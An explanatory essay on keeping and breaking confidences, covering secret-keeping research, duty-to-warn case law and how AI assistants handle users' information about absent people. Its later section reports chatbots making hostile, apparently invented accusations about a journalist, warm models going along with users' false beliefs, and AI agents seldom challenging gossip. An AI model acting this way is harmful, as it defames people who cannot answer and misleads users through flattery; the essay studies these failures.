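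Keeping a secret can also be hard work. In *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets*, Slepian and Greenaway (2018) found that the more a secret overlaps with the confidant's own social circle, the more often the confidant has to conceal it and the more burdensome it feels. Ana is in this position every time she sees her mother. In their research review, *Revealing secrets*, Nguyen and Slepian (2022) treat whether this burden leads people to tell as an open question, though it plausibly could.

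However, people who reveal a secret often look bad even to observers who think they did the right thing. George Mason University's *Know a secret you're burning to share?* (2024) reports this result from studies by Einav Hart and three colleagues, who had started with 332 Reddit posts about dilemmas over other people's secrets. A friend who wants to be trusted again therefore has a reason to keep quiet whatever the secret is.

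Passing on someone else's secret may not bring friends closer, either. In *Just between us* (2024), 126 people reported over ten weeks on the secrets they exchanged with three friends. Sharing more secrets about oneself was consistently associated with closer friendships. The results for secrets about third parties were mixed, and the short-term associations differed from the cumulative ones. Most research on confidants concerns secrets that people tell about themselves, so this is one of the few studies about Leo's situation, in which the person telling the secret isn't its owner.

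### Whether warm people are less discreet

Warm people seem to hear more secrets. In *To Whom Do We Confide Our Secrets?*, Slepian and Kirby (2018) measured four traits that are often lumped together as friendly or outgoing: compassion (feeling for others and wanting to help), politeness (respect for rules and social norms), assertiveness (readiness to take charge) and enthusiasm (cheerful sociability). Participants then counted the secrets others had confided in them across 14 categories, including infidelity, abortion and drinking problems.

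Compassionate and assertive people had heard more secrets, and polite and enthusiastic people had heard fewer. In the first survey of 200 people, each extra point of compassion on a five-point scale was associated with hearing 46% more secrets, holding the other three traits equal. In two larger surveys that controlled for more traits, the increases were 31% and 23%. When participants instead rated five of their friends, the increase was about 12%. This last design avoids the problem that people who call themselves compassionate may also overstate how much others trust them.

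But the effects are small. The simple correlation between compassion and the number of secrets ranged from 0.07 to 0.15, so compassion alone explained at most about 2% of the variation. Slepian and Kirby also used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. In the first survey the variance was nearly seven times the mean, so the method makes the results look more certain than they are. After a rough correction, the finding on compassion holds, but the one on politeness can't be distinguished from chance in that survey. The larger surveys did find an effect of politeness in the same direction.

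None of this measures whether compassionate people keep the secrets they hear. Slepian and Kirby suggest that people avoid confiding in enthusiasts partly because an enthusiast might let something slip in the excitement of helping, but they didn't test this. The nearest evidence is in Nguyen and Slepian's review, which reports that confidants are more discreet when they are more satisfied with their relationship to the person who confided in them, but more likely to tell a third party they feel close to. A warm person tends to have many relationships of both kinds. Ana's affection for Leo gives her a reason to keep his secret, but she is also fond of their mother, which gives her a reason to share it with her.

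Compassion might also weaken one motive for breaking a confidence, since a confidant who isn't outraged has less wish to punish. But a compassionate confidant could still feel outraged on behalf of whoever got hurt, such as Leo's children.

The number of secrets someone holds and the chance of revealing each one are easy to confuse, because both affect how many leaks other people notice. The expected number of revealed secrets is

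expected leaks = secrets held × chance of revealing each

Suppose an average confidant holds 8 secrets, about the mean in the first survey, and reveals 26% of them. A warmer confidant, one point higher in compassion, holds about 11. The table shows what happens if the warmer person is equally discreet, more discreet or less discreet.

| Confidant | Secrets held | Chance of revealing each | Expected leaks |
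|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 26% | 2.1 |
| Warmer, equally discreet | 11 | 26% | 2.9 |
| Warmer, more discreet | 11 | 19% | 2.1 |
| Warmer, less discreet | 11 | 35% | 3.9 |

An acquaintance who only counted leaks would judge the second person to be a worse confidant than the first, although a secret is equally safe with either. The third person leaks as much in total as the first but is clearly the better choice for Leo. The figures are only illustrative because they combine two surveys with different lists of secrets.

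On present evidence, people confide somewhat more in warm people, and there is no good reason to think warm people are worse at keeping secrets. Assistants can hold far more confidences than a person, so even a low rate of disclosure could expose many. An assistant that held ten million confidences and revealed one in a thousand would expose 10,000, despite being far more discreet than the average friend. A warmer assistant that drew out twice as many and revealed the same share would expose 20,000.

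The chance of revealing a secret also grows with the number of opportunities. Salerno and Slepian asked whether people had ever told, which might cover many years. A confidant with a 1% chance of telling on each of 30 occasions would have a 26% chance of telling at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰). Most tests of models measure leaks per task or per conversation, so a model that leaks in 5% of tasks isn't necessarily more discreet than people who reveal 26% of the secrets they're told over a lifetime. An assistant that Ana uses every day would soon have had more opportunities to tell than most of her friends have had.

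### Which patterns could recur in an assistant

Of these patterns, the over-full reply is the closest to what models do. A doctor who gives the reason for Leo's sick leave when asked only for its dates is acting much like a model that adds whatever it can find to an email. Both probably do this because the extra detail looks helpful and nothing forces them to choose what to leave out. Unfortunately, this pattern also has the least evidence about people, so there is no human rate to compare with the measured leakage of models.

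Like human helpers, assistants can be overheard, such as when they reply in a group chat or their replies are read aloud to a room. As with the curtained rooms, changing the setting may help more than improving the speaker's behavior. Assistants can also break a confidence without using names, since details can identify Leo as surely as his name.

An assistant that searches Ana's entire message history to plan a dinner opens records it doesn't need, and the result for Leo may be the same as if a nosy colleague had snooped through them. But the assistant searches to complete a task, which makes some remedies easier. A developer can restrict which records a task may open without having to overcome anyone's wish to look.

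Boredom, idle curiosity and personal gain lead some people to break confidences, but these motives have no obvious counterpart in an assistant. There is no sign that an assistant shares secrets to pass the time, and it has no neighbour whose test results it wants to know. Drug companies don't pay it, though its developer may profit from what users disclose. Nor does it seem to seek relief by unloading a heavy secret. But it lacks some of the restraints that hold people back, such as loyalty to Leo.

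Moral outrage is harder to classify. A model has learned from much human writing in which people expose wrongdoers and others applaud, so it might imitate the impulse. The more immediate risk is that the outrage comes from the user. If Ana is furious with Leo and wants to tell his whole family what he has done, an assistant trained to validate her feelings may help her write the message before either she or the assistant has considered whether she will regret it.

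The developer's staff can also have human motives for breaking a confidence. An employee who reviews chats can be bored, curious or open to a bribe, and may happen to know Leo.

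## When may or must a professional break a confidence to protect someone?

Suppose Leo tells his own counsellor that he drives his children to school after drinking. Professional codes allow the counsellor to disclose this without his consent if someone is in serious danger, but a court decides whether the counsellor is liable for disclosing it or for staying silent. The law varies by place. Therapists in California and Washington can have a legal duty to act, English doctors may disclose if the public interest is strong enough, and a Texas psychiatrist who warns a patient's intended victim violates a confidentiality statute.

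### The Tarasoff case

Most of the law on breaking a confidence to protect someone starts with Prosenjit Poddar's killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in Berkeley in 1969. Her parents alleged that Poddar, a voluntary outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, on 20 August that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. They said that he didn't name her, but that she was easy to identify as Tarasoff. The Supreme Court of California set out these allegations in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The court had to decide only whether the parents could sue, and the parties later settled, so no jury tested the allegations.

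Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation. Moore told the campus police and then wrote to their chief for help. Officers took Poddar into custody, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, ordered all copies and Moore's notes destroyed, and directed that nobody try to have Poddar confined.

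Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On 27 October, shortly after she returned, Poddar killed her. Moore had broken Poddar's confidence, but the people he told did not protect her.

A lower court dismissed the parents' case. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the California Supreme Court revived it and announced a duty to warn. A therapist who determined, or should have determined, that a warning was essential to avert danger from a patient had to give one. The full opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Tarasoff v. The Regents of the University of California*, gives a second ground. Poddar had broken off treatment after his encounter with the police, so the court reasoned that the "bungled" attempt to confine him might have made him more dangerous, and that those who increase a danger should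 warn the people it threatens. The parents could therefore sue the police too.

The court then reheard the case, and its July 1976 ruling replaced the first one. Therapists now had to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this might mean warning her, warning someone likely to tell her, calling the police or taking some other reasonable step. People still call this the "duty to warn", but under this ruling a warning was only one way to meet it. The judges also dropped the police from the case and held that the therapists were immune from liability for failing to confine Poddar.

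The duty depends on what lawyers call a special relationship. In American law, a person generally has no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers. Courts make an exception for someone with a special relationship to either the dangerous person or the victim, and the Supreme Court of California decided that treating Poddar was enough. It compared therapists to doctors, whom other courts had held liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. (Arguments about extending the duty to AI developers have to deal with the same requirement.)

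Leo's own counsellor has a special relationship with him. Ana's counsellor has heard about the drinking only from Ana and has no such relationship with Leo or his children, and so probably has no duty of this kind.

The judges wanted therapists to disclose a confidence only when necessary to avert danger to others, and to do so discreetly, protecting as much of the patient's privacy as safety allows. Patients often voice violent thoughts in therapy and seldom act on them, and routine disclosure would damage treatment. The opinion's best-known sentence, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", makes the exception sound broader than it is.

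### The dissents in Tarasoff

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies had told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority replied that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that a mistaken warning does far less harm than mistaken confinement. It called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for lives that might be saved.

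Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because the therapists had allegedly predicted that Poddar would kill. He objected to the ruling's other ground, that a therapist could be liable for failing to predict violence that colleagues would have predicted, and wrote that it would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". He doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting violence.

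Justice Clark, joined by one colleague, rejected the duty altogether. He argued that some people who need treatment would stay away if they knew a therapist might report them, and that those who came would say less. Patients who learned that their therapist had reported them would lose the trust that makes treatment work. Since far more patients make threats than carry them out, the duty would undermine treatment for many people in order to stop a few.

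Clark also argued that therapists who might have to pay damages for staying silent would, when in doubt, warn someone or have the patient committed. He cited an estimate that hospitals already confined as many as 20 harmless people for each one who would commit a violent act. He also thought California's legislature had settled the matter in favour of confidentiality when it passed a law on mental health treatment.

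Clark was sure the duty would produce "a net increase in violence", while the majority called the harm to patients "uncertain and conjectural". Neither side had measured how such a duty affects treatment or violence, because no state had yet imposed one.

### How the duty changed within the United States

California's legislature moved towards Mosk's position in the 1980s. Civil Code section 43.92 protects therapists from liability for failing to predict a patient's violence. They can be liable only if the patient "has communicated" to them a serious threat against someone they could reasonably identify. The statute was partly a response to a 1983 ruling that extended the duty to a threatened woman's young child, who was sitting next to her when the patient shot her.

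The wording left open what happens if someone other than the patient reports the threat. The California Court of Appeal considered such a case in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004). The patient, Geno Colello, was a former Los Angeles police officer who was distraught that his ex-girlfriend was seeing another man, Keith Ewing. In June 2001 Colello told his father that he was considering harming Ewing. The father told Colello's therapist, David Goldstein, who arranged for Colello to enter a hospital that evening. The hospital discharged him the next day, although Goldstein had urged its psychiatrist to keep him. A day later Colello killed Ewing and then himself.

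Goldstein argued that he was immune because Colello had never told him of the threat directly. The judges disagreed because the law treats a close relative's report of a patient's threat as the patient's own communication if the relative tells the therapist in order to help with treatment. They noted that Goldstein had found the father's information credible enough to send Colello to hospital. They decided only that a court had to consider what the father had said, not that Goldstein should have warned Ewing.

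If Ana called Leo's therapist with a credible report that Leo had threatened to hurt someone, her report could therefore count in California as if it had come from Leo. The ruling does not cover a call Ana made to her own therapist about Leo.

Washington went further in *Volk v. DeMeerleer*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 2016. Howard Ashby, a psychiatrist, had treated Jan DeMeerleer for nine years. DeMeerleer had spoken of suicidal and homicidal thoughts but had never named his former fiancée, Rebecca Schiering, or her children as targets. In July 2010, three months after his last appointment, DeMeerleer killed Schiering and her nine-year-old son, tried to kill another son, and then took his own life.

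The court held that a mental health professional must take reasonable care to protect a patient's foreseeable victims, whether or not the patient has named them. It left a jury to decide whether the victims in this case were foreseeable. Physicians Insurance's *Guidance on New Duty to Warn or Protect Standards* (2017) told the state's clinicians that the duty now clearly covered voluntary patients and reached beyond victims whom a therapist could reasonably identify. Saul Levin, then head of the American Psychiatric Association, called the ruling troubling in Psychiatric News' *Court Expands Tarasoff Duties in Washington State*. Clinicians might now have to question patients about vague statements and infer a victim from past sessions.

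That is a fair worry, especially as DeMeerleer's friends and relatives said that nobody who saw him in his last days had suspected what he would do. But the family's expert witness mostly criticized Ashby's care, saying that Ashby should have asked more about DeMeerleer's suicidal thoughts and arranged follow-up appointments. A therapist can do both without breaking a confidence, so a duty towards unnamed victims may sometimes call for better treatment rather than disclosure.

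Texas refused to create a duty to warn. Freddy Ray Lilly's psychiatrist, Renu Thapar, wrote in August 1988 that Lilly "feels like killing" his stepfather but had decided not to. Lilly left hospital after seven days and shot his stepfather dead within a month. Lilly's mother sued Thapar for failing to warn the family or the police.

The Texas Supreme Court unanimously ruled against her in 1999 in *Thapar v. Zezulka*, reproduced on FindLaw. State law allowed, but did not require, a therapist to tell medical staff or the police about a probable and imminent injury. It had no exception for telling the person under threat, and it did not protect therapists who disclosed a threat in good faith. If the court had added a duty to warn, a therapist would have risked a suit from the patient for disclosing a threat that proved idle, or from the victim's family for not disclosing one that proved real.

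The Texas opinion treats the law as the legislature's choice and doesn't settle whether that choice was wise. Under that law, a psychiatrist may phone the police about a threatened stepfather but may not phone the stepfather, even though he has the most reason to protect himself.

### Permission to disclose in England and Canada

*Confidentiality and the Sharing of Information* lists three grounds on which English law lets a professional override a confidence: a legal requirement, the subject's consent and an overriding public interest. The leading case on the third is the Court of Appeal's *W v. Egdell* (1989, reported 1990). W had shot seven people, killing five, and was detained indefinitely in a secure hospital. When he sought his release, his solicitors hired a psychiatrist, Dr Egdell, to write an independent report.

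Egdell found that W had a long-standing interest in making bombs, which he thought the hospital had overlooked. W's solicitors withdrew the application and kept the report to themselves. Egdell contacted the hospital's acting medical director, who suggested he ask the solicitors for consent. They refused, but he sent the hospital the report anyway and pressed it to send a copy to the Home Office, the government department that controlled W's release. W sued him for breach of confidence and lost.

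Lord Justice Bingham insisted that there was a public interest on both sides. W had a private wish to suppress the report, but society also benefits when patients can trust their doctors, and a man seeking release needs an adviser who is "reliably discreet". W's record of killings and a real risk that officials might release him without knowing an important fact outweighed these interests. Egdell could therefore take reasonable steps to inform the responsible authorities, but he could not have told a newspaper or gossiped about W with friends. Bingham also said that the judge in such a case must weigh the interests independently, so a doctor's sincere belief that disclosure is right is not a complete defence.

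Canada's leading case concerned an even better-protected confidence. A man accused of sexually assaulting a prostitute saw a psychiatrist at his lawyer's request, after the lawyer told him the consultation was privileged. He described detailed plans to murder prostitutes in one district of Vancouver. When the psychiatrist learned that the sentencing judge would not see his opinion, he asked a court for permission to reveal it. The trial judge ordered him to reveal it, but an appeal court changed the order to allow disclosure without requiring it.

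A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld that permission in *Jones v. Smith* (1999), usually cited as *Smith v. Jones*. It asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether that risk was death or serious bodily harm, and whether the danger was imminent. It counted prostitutes in that district as an identifiable group. Serious psychological harm could qualify as bodily harm, but a planned non-violent crime could not justify setting the privilege aside. An Ontario court asked the same three questions in 2020, according to an extract in Alexi's *Can solicitor-client privilege be set aside in the interest of public safety?*.

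All nine judges in the Canadian case agreed that somebody should warn the authorities, but three of them would have released only the psychiatrist's opinion and withheld the man's confession. They had a point, since his lawyer had told him that his words were protected. A comment in the Alberta Law Review, also titled *Smith v. Jones*, expresses unease that the court had advertised lawyers as "leaky vessels for secrets", especially for the secrets clients most want to keep.

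Keeping a confidence can also endanger someone when there is no threat of violence. The English case *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020) concerned a man with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder that each of his children had a 50% chance of inheriting. He was receiving psychiatric care after killing his wife, and his daughter took part in family therapy with him. She was pregnant, and he refused to let the clinicians tell her his diagnosis because he feared she would end the pregnancy. She learned of it by accident after the birth and later tested positive.

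The daughter sued, saying that she would have had a test and an abortion if she had known in time. The judge accepted that the clinicians had a legal duty to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality and the public interest in keeping medical confidences. She still lost, because the judge found the decision to stay silent reasonable and was not persuaded that she would have ended the pregnancy. The clinicians knew her and knew she was pregnant, so the ruling does not mean that doctors must trace every relative of every patient with a genetic condition.

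### Child abuse and American health privacy

The law on child abuse leaves professionals much less choice. Every American state requires some professionals to report suspected abuse or neglect, and some states require everyone to. The Texas law quoted in the *Thapar* opinion covers any person with "cause to believe" that abuse or neglect has harmed a child. It criminalizes failure to report and protects people who report in good faith. The Texas judges cited this law as an example of what a legislature does when it wants to require disclosure.

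Child-abuse reporting laws can apply even when the suspected abuser isn't the professional's client. If Ana tells a Texas counsellor that Leo's drinking has led him to neglect his children, the counsellor may have to report him, although the counsellor has never met Leo and would have no duty to warn anyone if he threatened an adult. The threshold is also lower than in the cases about violence, because the reporter doesn't have to establish that the abuse happened or that more is imminent. The report goes to officials who can investigate, which is safer for everyone than a counsellor confronting a parent. However, some families face an investigation over a mistake, and some parents may avoid asking for help.

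Federal health privacy rules in the United States, known as HIPAA, permit but do not require a health provider to disclose information when the provider believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to a person or the public. The provider may tell only someone reasonably able to help, which can include the target. The disclosure must also comply with other applicable law and professional ethics, so a Texas psychiatrist must still follow the stricter state statute.

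| Law | Must or may | Who has to be at risk | Who can be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, *Tarasoff* as limited by statute | Must protect | A reasonably identifiable victim | The victim and the police |
| Washington, *Volk* | Must protect | Foreseeable victims, named or not | Depends on professional standards |
| Texas, *Thapar* | May disclose | The patient or others, with injury probable and imminent | Medical staff or the police |
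| England, *Egdell* | May disclose | The public, if the risk is real | The responsible authorities |
| Canada, *Smith v. Jones* | May disclose | An identifiable person or group | The police and prosecutors |
| HIPAA | May disclose | A person or the public | Anyone reasonably able to prevent the harm |
| Texas child-abuse law | Must report | A child | The authorities |

### A test in six steps

These laws share enough to suggest a practical test, although no court requires every part of it. We can illustrate the test with Leo, who admitted to his own counsellor that he drives his children after drinking.

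1. How serious is the harm? A crash could kill the children or someone else on the road, so Leo's case passes easily. If he had confessed to hiding debts from his wife, the counsellor could stop here.

2. How likely is it, and how soon? Leo did it last week and expects to drive tomorrow. A single drive years ago would be different. The harm doesn't always have to be close, though. W was unlikely to leave hospital for many months, but decisions about his release were approaching, and Bingham thought that Egdell "had to act when he did or not at all". The counsellor should also ask when the last good chance to prevent the harm will come.

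3. Is there an identifiable victim? The children are easy to identify and other road users are not. Some laws insist on this, while in Washington it is enough that the victims were foreseeable. It matters in practice because a counsellor can't warn a person nobody can identify, and may have to contact an authority instead.

4. Would a less intrusive step work? The counsellor can ask Leo to give up his car keys, to let his wife do the school run, or to tell her himself. Asking for his consent also belongs here, and Egdell at least tried to get it. But a conversation that leaves Leo driving tomorrow has not solved the problem, and with a violent client it might give the client time to act first.

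5. Who can act? Leo's wife can drive the children herself. In Britain, the General Medical Council allows a doctor to contact the licensing agency about a patient who keeps driving when unfit, if persuasion fails. Contacting an institution isn't always enough: the police released Poddar, and the hospital discharged Colello after a day.

6. How little need the counsellor say? The wife needs to know that Leo has been drinking before he drives. She doesn't need his account of their marriage. A recipient who has to make a difficult decision may need more, however. W's lawyers argued that Egdell should have sent only the crucial part of his report, and the Court of Appeal disagreed, because officials could not judge his opinion without the facts behind it.

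A disclosure that passes all six steps can still be illegal. Leo's wife may be the best person to tell, but if the counsellor is a mental health professional in Texas, the statute in *Thapar* does not permit telling her. The counsellor would have to tell the police or medical staff instead, or make a report under the child-abuse law if it applies.

A careful professional can do the most for Leo at the fourth and sixth steps, because they affect how much of what he confided stays private even when the danger is real. The second step is the hardest because it requires a prediction.

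### How well clinicians predict violence

The research available in 1976 was discouraging about clinicians' ability to predict violence, but later findings have been somewhat better. *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. It compared patients whom clinicians expected to be violent with similar patients who raised no such concern. In the first group, 53% became violent, compared with 36% in the second. The clinicians' predictions were better than chance for men but not for women, whose violence they underestimated.

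Structured questionnaires and scoring systems also help up to a point. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) pooled 73 samples, totalling almost 25,000 people, in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*. With tools designed to predict violence, 41% of people rated moderate or high risk went on to be violent, compared with 9% of those rated low risk. The tools were therefore much better at identifying people who were probably safe than those who were dangerous.

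Both studies counted violence that was far more common than murder. Rare events are much harder to predict, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients who voice a threat will go on to attack someone seriously, and that a clinician correctly flags 70% of the attackers and wrongly flags 30% of the others:

correct warnings = 0.7 × 10 = 7

unnecessary warnings = 0.3 × 990 = 297

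Only about 2% of the 304 warnings would be correct, even though the clinician's judgement was well above chance. The majority in *Tarasoff* might still accept this, on the view that a warning does the patient little harm and could save a life. Clark would count the other 297 as damaged treatments. The majority and Clark disagreed more about how much harm a false alarm does than about how accurate therapists are.

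A specific threat from a patient who has named a victim and a date and bought a gun is much better evidence of future violence than a diagnosis or a general risk score. This is a good reason to tie the duty to a serious threat against an identifiable person, as California's statute does, and to be wary of Washington's broader rule. The narrower rule would miss patients like DeMeerleer, but it is far from clear that a broader one would identify them.

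### What the duty did to therapists and homicide rates

*Tarasoff, Myth and Reality* (Givelber, Bowers and Blitch, 1984), the best-known early study of therapists, surveyed psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers in several American cities a few years after the 1976 ruling. Most had heard of the case, and many outside California wrongly thought it bound them. Many also believed it required them to warn the victim, when it required only reasonable care.

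The survey gives some support to each side. Many therapists already felt ethically obliged to protect potential victims, so the ruling didn't force an unfamiliar practice on them. They also reported being more willing to warn people than before, and the common misreading of the ruling would tend to push them towards warnings when closer supervision or a change in treatment might be enough. But therapists were describing their own beliefs and habits, and the survey couldn't count the people who never sought therapy because they feared exposure, who are central to Clark's argument.

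In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5%. States introduced duty-to-warn laws at different times, and some required disclosure while others only allowed it or had no rule. Edwards could therefore compare the change in homicides in states that adopted a mandatory duty with the change elsewhere over the same years.

He used a fixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

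homicide rate = state effect + year effect + β × mandatory law + other factors + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana having more homicides than Vermont in most years. The year effect accounts for changes that affect the whole country. "Mandatory law" is 1 in the years when a state has such a law and 0 otherwise, so β is the change that remains after these two effects when a state adopts one. For example, if homicides fell by 10% in adopting states and 15% elsewhere, the model would attribute the gap of about five points to the law.

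That attribution is sound only if homicide rates in the two groups of states would have followed parallel trends without the laws. American homicide rates rose and fell steeply in the 1980s and 1990s, partly with the trade in crack cocaine, and much more sharply in some places than others, while many states were adopting these laws. Controlling for factors such as income and policing can remove some of the distortion, but a state where violence was rising might also have been more likely to pass a law about dangerous patients.

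The states are also hard to classify. Washington had a statute about threats against identifiable victims and a broader court-made duty, and lawyers disputed for years how the two related. If therapists misunderstood the law as often as Givelber and colleagues found, a state's legal category may be a poor guide to what they did. Such misunderstandings would usually make a real effect look smaller, so they don't explain why Edwards found a fairly large one.

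The main reason for doubt is the size of the effect. Most killers are not in therapy and would not have gone even without the law. If people who were in treatment, or would have sought it without the law, committed 10% of all homicides, the number they commit would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. If they committed 5%, that number would have to double. An effect that large is possible if many potentially violent people avoid treatment, but it would be surprising from a legal rule that most patients have probably never heard of.

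Edwards's estimate is still a reason to take Clark's warning seriously, since it points in the direction he predicted and no equally direct study shows that mandatory duties save lives. But it is too uncertain to show that the duty causes deaths. We can't tell from state homicide totals whether the killers had avoided treatment, said less to their therapists or had no contact with mental health care. A better study would link homicide records to treatment records and check whether people at risk stopped seeking help after their state changed its law.

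## How should an assistant treat a confidence in ordinary conversation?

Duty-to-warn law covers only a small share of the confidences people pass on. Usually nobody is in danger, and the person talking wants advice or sympathy. Suppose Leo drinks alone at home in the evenings and never drives afterwards. Ana's assistant has no threat to deal with, but must still decide how much to ask about him, how to talk about him and what to tell the rest of the family.

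### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains specific rules with sample replies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, so Claude has to work out more of a case like Ana's for itself. Judgement can adapt to a particular family, but it also makes Claude's behaviour harder for Leo, or anyone else, to predict.

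Under OpenAI's privacy rule, models should decline requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even if it is online. What counts as private "depends in part on context". For example, a model should give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. Other examples involve estate agents and a company's employees, so the rule seems aimed mainly at users looking people up. It would cover a relative who asked the assistant about Leo's drinking, but Ana already has the private information about Leo, so she isn't requesting it.

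A separate rule covers private content that users give the model in messages, files or connected accounts. If nobody has said what can be shared, the model should lean towards treating the content as confidential. Before sending any of it to an outsider for the user, it should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether the disclosure is reasonable and within the scope of the request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to analyse customer feedback with an outside service and post a summary on a public blog. The model should propose removing identifying details and showing the user a draft first. Those customers are in much the same position as Leo, since they never agreed to appear on a blog.

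These rules protect Leo in roughly the way the professional codes do. The assistant should keep quiet about him because Ana supplied the information, and she can usually authorize the assistant to share it. Because a disclosure must be reasonable, the assistant has some grounds to hesitate on Leo's behalf, but it could also judge what is reasonable by Ana's interests alone.

OpenAI also has guidance on how its models should talk about absent people. When a user complains about a coworker who types slowly, the model should sympathize with the frustration without mocking the coworker. When a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand them, the model should suggest talking to the friends. It would violate the guidance if it agreed that people let you down and offered itself as a substitute.

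OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes mention no change to the privacy rules, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't itemize. OpenAI also cautions that the Spec is partly a target and that its models don't yet follow it perfectly. OpenAI wants the default style to be "warm, empathetic, and helpful" (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*), so its models have to be both friendly and discreet.

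### Who should control the information

The simplest view is that Ana is free to use what she knows. Leo's drinking is part of her life too, since she worries about him and may have lent him money. She knows the family far better than an assistant does, and she is the one who has to face Leo if she breaks her promise.

OpenAI makes a similar argument for letting models translate or reformat sensitive material that a user supplies. The user already has it, so working on it adds very little risk. That is true when the result goes back to Ana, but not when it goes to her mother, who didn't have the information before.

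Someone who starts from Leo's position will say that Leo has a claim of his own. He has the most to lose if the secret spreads, yet he can't object, correct Ana's account or ask the assistant to forget it. Ana also made him a promise. An assistant that considered only its user would ignore the person its mistakes could hurt most.

But Leo's claim can't be a veto. People who treat their families badly are often the ones who most want silence, and a veto would leave their relatives with nobody to ask for help. A fact can also belong to several people. The end of Leo's marriage is as much his wife's business as his, so he can't decide alone who may hear about it.

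Under contextual integrity, where the information may go depends on the setting in which Leo confided it. Ana can therefore reasonably describe his drinking to a counsellor but not to his boss, even if she uses the same words. But an assistant knows the setting only from what Ana tells it. Families also disagree about what a sister may tell a mother, and some family norms mainly protect people who behave badly.

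| Situation | The information is Ana's | Leo has his own claim | The setting decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wants advice | Help her | Help her, and ask little about Leo | Help her, if confidants normally seek advice |
| Ana wants to tell their mother | Help her write it | Ask Leo first | Remind her what Leo asked |
| Their mother asks the assistant | Ana hasn't agreed, so keep quiet | Leo hasn't agreed, so keep quiet | Leo excluded her, so keep quiet |
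| Ana wants an email to a relative | Include whatever Ana approves | Leave out Leo's news | Include what the relative needs for the purpose |

The views lead to the same answer when Ana and Leo's mother asks, and nearly the same answer when Ana wants advice. They differ mainly over Ana's wish to tell someone else. The setting is the best guide there because it depends on who will receive the information, which affects Leo most. When the assistant can't tell what the setting allows, Ana should decide. Leo's claim is still a good reason for the assistant to mention his request to her and leave out details the recipient doesn't need.

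### Gossip and its uses

Talk about an absent person can hurt them even if the listener never repeats it, because it can change what the listener thinks of them. Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, argue that chatbots can gossip about people as well as make false statements about them. They define gossip as "juicy" talk between a speaker and a listener about an absent subject. Juicy information isn't common knowledge, and it usually suggests that the subject has broken some norm. Saying that a colleague is a nightmare to work with is gossip, for example, but saying that she has a bad cold is not.

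Krueger and Osler's main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote in 2023 about an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Other companies' chatbots later made hostile remarks when people asked about him. Meta's Llama 3 ended a long complaint with "I hate Kevin Roose". Krueger and Osler think the chatbots invented some of the accusations, since as far as they know nobody else had made them. This is hard to establish because Roose's article drew so much public comment. The harms they describe include a damaged reputation, lost work, shame and lasting distress, and these are plausible wherever the accusations came from.

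Most of those harms occur only if the judgement reaches an employer, a lender or the public, and in a private chat it reaches only Ana. But Leo cares about her opinion more than almost anyone else's, and if an assistant persuades her that he is manipulative, he may lose the one person he trusted with his secret.

Krueger and Osler point out that human listeners usually check gossip against what they know, and may reply that even a difficult colleague wouldn't do such a thing. An assistant can't check Ana's account this way because it has never met Leo and has heard only her side, but it can ask her whether there might be another explanation.

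Models may also be less inclined than people to object to gossip. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, with PTT, a large Taiwanese forum for people. The agents gossiped less, but when they did, another agent challenged the judgement in only 21.3% of threads with usable replies, compared with 65.1% among people. When an early reply agreed with the gossip, no later reply challenged it in 83.6% of agent threads and 44.7% of human ones.

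The comparison is rough because the forums differ in language and period, and a language model classified the replies. After corrections based on checks by human annotators, the human rate of challenge was somewhere between 1.5 and 3.6 times the agents' rate. Agents answering each other in public may also behave differently from an assistant talking to Ana. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that warm models readily accept their users' false beliefs.

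Talking about absent people is not bad in general. Hua and colleagues cite research suggesting that gossip binds groups, enforces norms and spreads the information about reputations that people need to cooperate. Much of it also concerns the speaker's own life, and people can hardly describe a relationship without describing the other person in it. Of the 423 human episodes they classed as gossip about peers, 404 came from a board about dating and relationships, where the subjects were partners, exes and love interests.

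People who confide in an assistant often need a judgement too. Someone whose friend keeps borrowing money and never repays it may want to know whether they are being unreasonable, and an assistant would be little help if it declined to assess the friend's conduct. Ana's request for advice about Leo fits Krueger and Osler's definition of gossip fairly well, because his relapse is private and many people would disapprove of it. So an assistant can't avoid harm just by avoiding gossip in this sense.

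A better rule is to respond to the conduct Ana describes and avoid guessing about what she hasn't described. If she says Leo lied to her about money, the assistant can agree that this was wrong and that she has reason to be hurt. It has no basis for saying that he is a liar by nature or that he is probably lying to his wife too.

### Joining in and refusing to help

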